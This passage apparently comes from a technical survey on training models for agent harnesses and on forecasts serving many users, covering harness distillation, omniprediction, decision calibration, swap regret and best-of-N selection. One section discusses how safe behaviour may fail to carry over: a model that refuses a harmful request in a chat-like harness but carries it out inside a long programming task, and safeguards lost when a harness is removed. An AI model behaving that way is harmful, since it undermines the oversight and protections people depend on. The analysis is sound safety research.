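| Untrained, simple harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Distilled separately for each domain, simple harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Distilled for all domains together, simple harness | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

The distilled models nearly doubled the average success rate in the simple harness and used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model in the specialised harnesses. It is less certain that they succeed slightly more often than the untrained model in those harnesses, because each test had at most 100 scored items. A model trained to use a specialised harness might also do better than the untrained one.

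In chemistry, the distilled model still performed worse than the specialised harness. That harness contained chemical knowledge and code for checking molecules, while the spreadsheet and AppWorld harnesses mostly enforced procedures such as inspecting a file before changing it. A model can learn such procedures from a few hundred examples more easily than it can learn chemistry. Training one model for all three domains avoids choosing between models, but it lost much of the gain in AppWorld and chemistry.

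Experiments on the chemistry tasks support translating the guidance. Training the student directly on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the simple harness left it at 12%. Training it on those from the specialised harness reduced it to 3%, because it kept calling tools it didn't have. Review with the harness's guidance gave 30%, compared with 11% for review without it. Review by a model that knew the correct answers gave 15%, although 98.6% of those training runs succeeded, probably because the reviewer corrected the student in ways that it couldn't reproduce without the answers.

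The method needs a capable reviewer, and the reviews made data collection in chemistry take 2.4 times as long. Some functions also have to stay in the harness. For instance, a model can't easily take over managing its own context, because it receives only what the harness passes on.

### Joint design and users with their own harness

A company that sells a complete agent has good reason to design the model and harness together, because customers will use the combination. By training in the product's harness, the model can learn to work with its summaries and stopping rules, and engineers can change the harness when the model's failures show what is missing. Ye and colleagues describe several methods that alternate between improving the harness and training the model, or do both at once, and conclude that the two can reinforce each other.

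The best harness also depends on the model. In the Harness-Zero experiments, moving the untrained Qwen model from the simple harness to Claude Code lowered its average score from 23.3% to 15.9%. The AppWorld harness developed for that model raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 75.0% to 91.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which already scored 96.4% without the harness, completed one fewer scenario with it. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model. This is consistent with the case for joint design, but Claude Code might also have helped other companies' models.

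Some customers have reasons to use their own harness. A bank may need particular permissions and records of every action, and a software company may have built its tools and tests around an existing agent. These customers usually can't retrain a closed model to fit their harness. If the model works well only in its developer's harness, they must rebuild their systems or accept worse results, and they will find it harder to change suppliers later. Designing the model and harness together can also cause problems for the developer, since a major update to the harness may leave the model trained for an outdated version.

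The MedAgentBench results suggest that serving both groups need not lower scores much. With the same number of training runs, a model trained by reinforcement learning in all three harnesses scored 2.3 points lower in Terminus-2 than one trained only there, a difference well within the margin of error. With native function calls, it scored 18.8 points higher than the Terminus-2 specialist. If these were the only two harnesses in use, the specialist would solve more tasks overall only if Terminus-2 ran more than 89% of them. HarnessBandit's results are less favourable to broad training, because training on a mix of six harnesses did far worse in OpenClaw than training on a mix of two.

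A sensible compromise is to use many harnesses in supervised training, where dependence on one does the most harm, and then do much of the reinforcement learning in the product's own harness. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models kept the skills they had learned from supervised training in three harnesses after later reinforcement learning in one. Those experiments used small models and harnesses the developer could list in advance, and preparing for unknown harnesses is harder.

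### Does safe behaviour carry over?

These experiments measure task success and sometimes cost, but none tests whether safe behaviour carries over from one harness to another. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat-like harness but carry it out when the same request arrives as a step in a long programming task. It might also ask before deleting files only because its training harness always paused at that point, and this kind of control-flow overfitting would be dangerous in a harness that doesn't pause.

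Some safeguards are part of the harness and are lost when it is removed. Zhang and colleagues list permissions, limits on side effects and points that require human approval among the things a harness controls. Distillation can train a model to follow such rules without the harness, but less reliably than code enforces them. Ye and colleagues looked at 26 tasks in which the untrained model protected filled-in spreadsheet cells only when it had the specialised harness. The distilled model protected them in 24 of those tasks without that harness. Two failures in 26 may be acceptable for a spreadsheet, but a rule against deleting a company's database should stay in code that can block the action every time.

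Safety comparisons across harnesses can mislead, because an agent that can't operate a harness can't do much harm in it. Suppose a model carries out 10% of harmful requests in one harness and 2% in another. It may be more cautious in the second harness, or most of its harmful tool calls may fail there. Testers should count attempted harmful actions as well as completed ones, and repeat the test after teaching the model to use the interface, for example through harness rehearsal on harmless tasks. A sharp rise in completed harmful actions afterwards would suggest that the earlier result reflected trouble using the harness.

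## Can a model be trained for selectors not known in advance?

A developer who can list the likely selectors can train with all of them, as some teams do with harnesses. Without such a list, the developer can instead train a model whose predictions are good enough for many users and let each user choose their own action. A perfect forecast would serve everyone. If the model correctly gives a patient a 40% chance of heart disease, a doctor needs no other number from it, whichever treatment they are considering. Real forecasts contain errors, and it is difficult to keep those errors harmless for a whole range of users at once.

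### Two users with different thresholds

Suppose a doctor prescribes a cheap drug for heart disease, and a surgeon offers a risky operation. For the doctor, an unnecessary prescription has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 4. For the surgeon, an unnecessary operation has a loss of 3 and a missed case has a loss of 2. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected loss from a missed case exceeds the expected loss from unnecessary treatment, so the doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 0.2, and the surgeon those whose risk is above 0.6.

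Imagine 300 patients in three equal groups, with true risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the expected total cost for each user under four sets of predictions:

| Predictions for the three groups | Doctor's cost | Surgeon's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 | 110 | 230 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.90 | 160 | 130 |
| 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 | 160 | 280 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 | 110 | 130 |

All four sets are *calibrated*, which means that among patients with the same prediction, the share who have the disease matches the predicted risk. For example, 65% of the 200 patients with a prediction of 0.65 have the disease. The first set is ideal for the doctor, who treats the last two groups alike, but it leads the surgeon to operate on 100 patients whose risk is only 0.4. Training on the doctor's regret alone can't distinguish this set from the true risks in the last row.

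### Omniprediction

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define a predictor that works for a whole family of losses L. It is an *omnipredictor*, relative to a class C of decision rules, if every loss ℓ in L has a function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ, with the minimum over all rules c in C

Here f(x) is the prediction, y is the outcome, and δ is a small allowance for error. The function k turns the prediction into an action, usually the one that would be best if the prediction were the true probability. In the doctor's case, the action is to prescribe the drug when f(x) is above 0.2. The developer trains f once, and later users can compute their own k without data.

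The strength of the guarantee depends on C. If C contains just "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the constant prediction of 0.47 is already an omnipredictor for the two users. The doctor then treats everyone and the surgeon treats no one, so each follows whichever of the two rules is better for them.

Simple models often fail this test. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) for two patient features x₁ and x₂. The doctor should treat when x₁ is more than 0.25 times x₂, and the surgeon when it is more than 1.5 times x₂. No single weighted sum of the features can produce both boundaries, so an omnipredictor has to be more complex than the linear rules it is compared with. According to *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026), earlier efficient methods for yes/no outcomes combine roughly 1/ε² models that each use one such sum, or about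 100 for an error of ε = 0.1.

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors through *multicalibration*, a condition from fairness research. The algorithm divides the cases into cells and predicts the average outcome in each. It then looks for a rule in C that still correlates with the outcome inside a cell. In the first row of the table, the last two groups share a cell. If C contains a rule that picks out the third group, the algorithm splits the cell, because that rule has a covariance of 0.125 with the disease there. It continues until the average covariance within cells is at most α for every rule.

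At that point the rules in C carry almost no information about the outcome within a typical cell, so none can do much better than a single action for the whole cell. The best such action is the one k gives for the cell's average. For a convex loss that changes by at most B when the action changes by 1, the extra loss is at most 2αB, plus a small constant for some losses. The doctor's loss has B = 4, so with α = 0.01 the extra loss is at most 0.08 per patient.

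The computation needed is polynomial in 1/α if the search for correlations is efficient, but the bounds are loose. At α = 0.1, the theorem's limit for a yes/no outcome is 192,000 cells, even with the best search that the definition permits. The limit grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

Convexity matters too. Gopalan and colleagues give a counterexample with three random bits, where the outcome is 1 if an even number of bits are 1. No weighted sum of the bits correlates with this outcome, so a single cell that always predicts ½ satisfies multicalibration. Decisions based on that prediction are wrong half the time, while a rule that answers 1 when at least two bits are 1 is wrong a quarter of the time. This rule thresholds a weighted sum, which creates a jump like the one in an argmax.

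### Simulated outcomes and the cost in data

Later methods handle such jumps with a recipe from 2023 that *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes. It compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the predictions:

real loss of the user's action ≈ simulated loss of that action ≤ simulated loss of a rival rule ≈ real loss of the rival rule

The inequality holds because the user picks the best action under the prediction, so training only has to make the two approximations hold. A form of calibration ensures the first, and the second follows if the predictions have no average bias on the cases that the rival rule selects.

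Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, obtain both from one condition, *step calibration*. It requires the average of y − p(x) to be close to zero for all thresholds v and w and every rival h, when cases outside p(x) ≤ v and h(x) ≤ w are counted as zero. This covers nearly all standard losses, including those with jumps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε² if the predictor may use randomness and like 1/ε³ if it must be deterministic. Learning for infinitely many losses can therefore take only about as much data as learning for one.

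Researchers have continued to extend omniprediction to more losses and outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers outcomes with more than two classes, and *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) covers another broad family of losses.

### Decision calibration

A classifier for skin diseases predicts a probability for every disease. Full calibration would require checking each combination of probabilities separately, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require only that the errors don't mislead a given set of decision-makers. A predictor p̂ has *decision calibration* if, for every loss ℓ and decision rule δ in the set,

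E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p̂(x)))]

where ŷ is an outcome simulated from the prediction and y is the real one. Users can then calculate the average cost of their decisions in advance. They also can't do better by adopting the decision rule of another user in the set.

Suppose a model predicts 0.05 for half of the first group of heart patients and 0.15 for the other half, although everyone in the group has a risk of 0.1. These predictions aren't calibrated, but they do no harm to the doctor or the surgeon, because each treats both halves alike and the errors cancel. But decision calibration doesn't require informative predictions. A model that predicts 0.47 for every patient also satisfies it, and a surgeon using that model would correctly expect a loss of 280.

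Zhao and colleagues start from an existing classifier and correct it in repeated steps:

1. Find the way of dividing the predictions among K actions that reveals the largest average errors.
2. Within each part, shift the predictions by the average error.
3. Repeat until no division reveals an error above the tolerance ε.

Each step reduces the squared error, so the procedure ends after a number of steps at most proportional to K/ε². The data requirement is polynomial in K, 1/ε and the number of classes. But the first step is hard to compute. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gradient descent can search.

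They tested the method on a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, using 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five steps were enough to bring the predicted losses much closer to the real ones, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the benefit was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. The restriction to K actions also matters for optimisers, because a route planner has dozens of routes to choose from even on a small grid.

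### Forecasts for many agents over time

The guarantees so far assume that new cases resemble the training data. A forecaster who publishes a prediction every day can avoid this assumption by correcting the forecasts as outcomes arrive. The usual measure in this setting is *swap regret*, the average amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. For example, a commuter might have done better by taking the train on every day they drove.

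A user who always chooses the action with the highest predicted payoff has low swap regret if, for each action, the forecasts are right on average over the days the user chooses it. When payoffs are linear in the predicted quantities, each action's average predicted payoff on those days matches its average real payoff. The chosen action had the highest predicted payoff on every one of those days, so no alternative would have done better on average.

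*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that meets any list of such conditions, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The average error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of days a condition applies, and grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. For a thousand users with five actions each, the list has 5,000 conditions. The forecaster has to know every user's payoffs.

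The method also works for route planning, where the number of routes can be exponential, because it sets conditions on individual roads rather than whole routes. One set of forecasts can serve drivers with different starts and destinations. Each driver does nearly as well as with the best fixed route, overall and on chosen subsets of days, such as rainy days on which their route includes a toll road.

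Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, remove the need to know the payoffs. They compare their rates with the best that forecasters could achieve through full calibration at the time. The table shows how total regret grows over T days and, in brackets, how many days bring the average down to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Quantities predicted | Full calibration | Roth and Shi |
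| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^0.67 (1,000) | T^0.5 (100) |
| 2 | T^0.80 (100,000) | T^0.63 (about 460) |
| 10 | T^0.95 (10²¹) | T^0.67 (1,000) |

With more than two quantities, Roth and Shi assume that the number of actions has a known limit and that users respond smoothly, so a small change in the forecast changes their choice probabilities only slightly. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of quantities, so the last row is a result about data rather than a practical method for ten roads.

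*Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) continues this work and bounds the expected value of the largest regret among all agents with a given number of actions. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) adds limits that users must respect over time, and bounds both the users' regret and how far they exceed those limits.

### Training over a distribution of tasks

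A developer can also apply decision-focused learning to many tasks directly. At each training step, the developer samples a task, consisting of a loss and a set of constraints, and updates the model to reduce its regret on that task. Over many steps, this minimises the average regret across tasks.

In the freight example, a model that predicts 3 and 2.8 for roads that really cost 1 and 0.8 still produces the right split, so training on the two roads alone never corrects the overestimate. If some training tasks also include the ferry, at its known cost of 3, the planner sends 27% of the freight by ferry. The ferry should carry none, so the regret gradient lowers both road predictions. The correction ends when the overestimate has fallen from 2 to 1.6, because the planner then stops using the ferry. Adding tasks where the ferry costs 2 would reduce the overestimate to 0.6.

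As training includes more kinds of tasks, fewer of the model's errors are harmless. With enough variety, this training should therefore resemble ordinary training for accuracy, and a misspecified model would lose some of the benefit of decision-focused learning. The model can also do poorly on a rare task even when its average result is good, because a task that makes up 1% of training has little influence on the gradient.

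Panprediction instead gives a guarantee for every task, meaning a group of cases such as patients over 70. Groups may overlap. The predictor must do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for every combination of group and loss. It may fall short by ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, which is 10ε for a group that makes up 1%. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 1,000 rival rules, going from 10 groups to 1,000 takes about 1.5 times as much data, while training a separate model for each group would take about 100 times as much. The developer still has to specify the possible groups, losses and rival rules before training.

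### Updating as the objective changes

In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) update the model as its environment changes. In each round, the optimiser acts on the predicted costs, and the algorithm updates the model's parameters once the true costs are known. Both the distribution of the features and the way they determine the costs may change between rounds.

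*Static regret* is the learner's total cost minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. *Dynamic regret* instead subtracts the total cost of using the best parameters for each round. Suppose a bridge closes halfway through a 100-day period. Parameters A lead to a daily cost of 10 before the closure and 20 after it, and parameters B to 20 before and 12 after. If these are the only choices, the best fixed parameters are A, with a total of 1,500, and switching from A to B at the closure gives 1,100. A learner with a total of 1,200 has a static regret of −300 but a dynamic regret of 100. In a changing environment, then, low static regret may be weak evidence that a learner performs well.

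Capitaine and colleagues give one algorithm for each measure. Both smooth the optimiser with a *log-barrier*, a penalty that rises steeply near the edge of the feasible set. This keeps the decision inside the set, where the decision has a useful derivative. DF-FTPL randomly perturbs the past losses and chooses the parameters that would have done best on the perturbed losses. It has a bound on static regret. DF-OGD takes gradient steps and has a bound on dynamic regret. Both bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They rely on near ties between decisions being rare and on a solver that can nearly minimise a non-convex function. In a knapsack experiment, both algorithms beat online versions of accuracy training and SPO+, whether or not the environment changed.

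The set of feasible decisions stays fixed in this theory, so it doesn't cover a reversed road or a smaller knapsack. The learner also adapts only after it has seen the new costs. An omnipredictor can be used with a new loss immediately, if the loss belongs to the family it was trained for.

### From forecasts to generated text

All these guarantees concern forecasts of well-defined quantities, and most also require a known family of losses. A written answer is harder to treat this way, because a selector may judge any property of it. Extending the guarantees to generated text and open-ended search is unproved, although researchers have carried over parts of the idea. (Generative models do appear in decision-focused learning, but in Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Gen-DFL* (2025) the model generates possible costs for a known optimiser.)

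The closest counterpart to decision calibration is *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024). It trains a model to write text that lets readers make calibrated forecasts, such as a clinical note that gives one diagnosis a 60% chance. The model first learns to summarize many sampled answers, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, where the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that a reader assigns to the correct answer to a related question.

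This reward favours honest confidence. If a diagnosis is right 60% of the time and the reader trusts the text, stating 60% scores −0.67 on average and stating 90% scores −0.98. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with this reward. It was about as accurate as models trained for factual accuracy and much better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies. The calibrated forecasts can serve many decisions, but the definition depends on a particular reader, and someone who interprets "fairly sure" differently may make worse forecasts.

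*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for best-of-N that doesn't assume a particular selector during training. It measures *coverage* by the share of answers in the training distribution that the model is at least N times less likely to write than that distribution is. If this share is small and the training data include good answers to the task, best-of-N succeeds with a number of samples proportional to N. Ordinary next-token training tends to make the share small, because the logarithmic loss heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer in the training data.

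This may help explain why ordinary language models work with so many kinds of selection. But in an experiment on a graph reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the usual measure of fit kept improving. A developer who plans to use best-of-N therefore shouldn't choose a saved model by that measure alone. The theorem also assumes that the selector recognises success, so it doesn't cover cases where a wrong answer persuades the selector.

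Calibrating the selector doesn't solve this problem, because search changes how often the selected high-scoring answers are correct. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, half the answers are correct, and the verifier gives a high score to exactly those. On hard prompts, every answer is wrong, but 5% get the same high score. If the model samples one answer per prompt, 91% of high-scoring answers are correct, so a high score of 0.91 is calibrated. With best-of-100, almost every hard prompt also yields a high-scoring answer, so only about half of the selected answers are correct. Calibrating the verifier separately on easy and hard prompts would reveal the error, but the developer would first have to know which prompts are hard.
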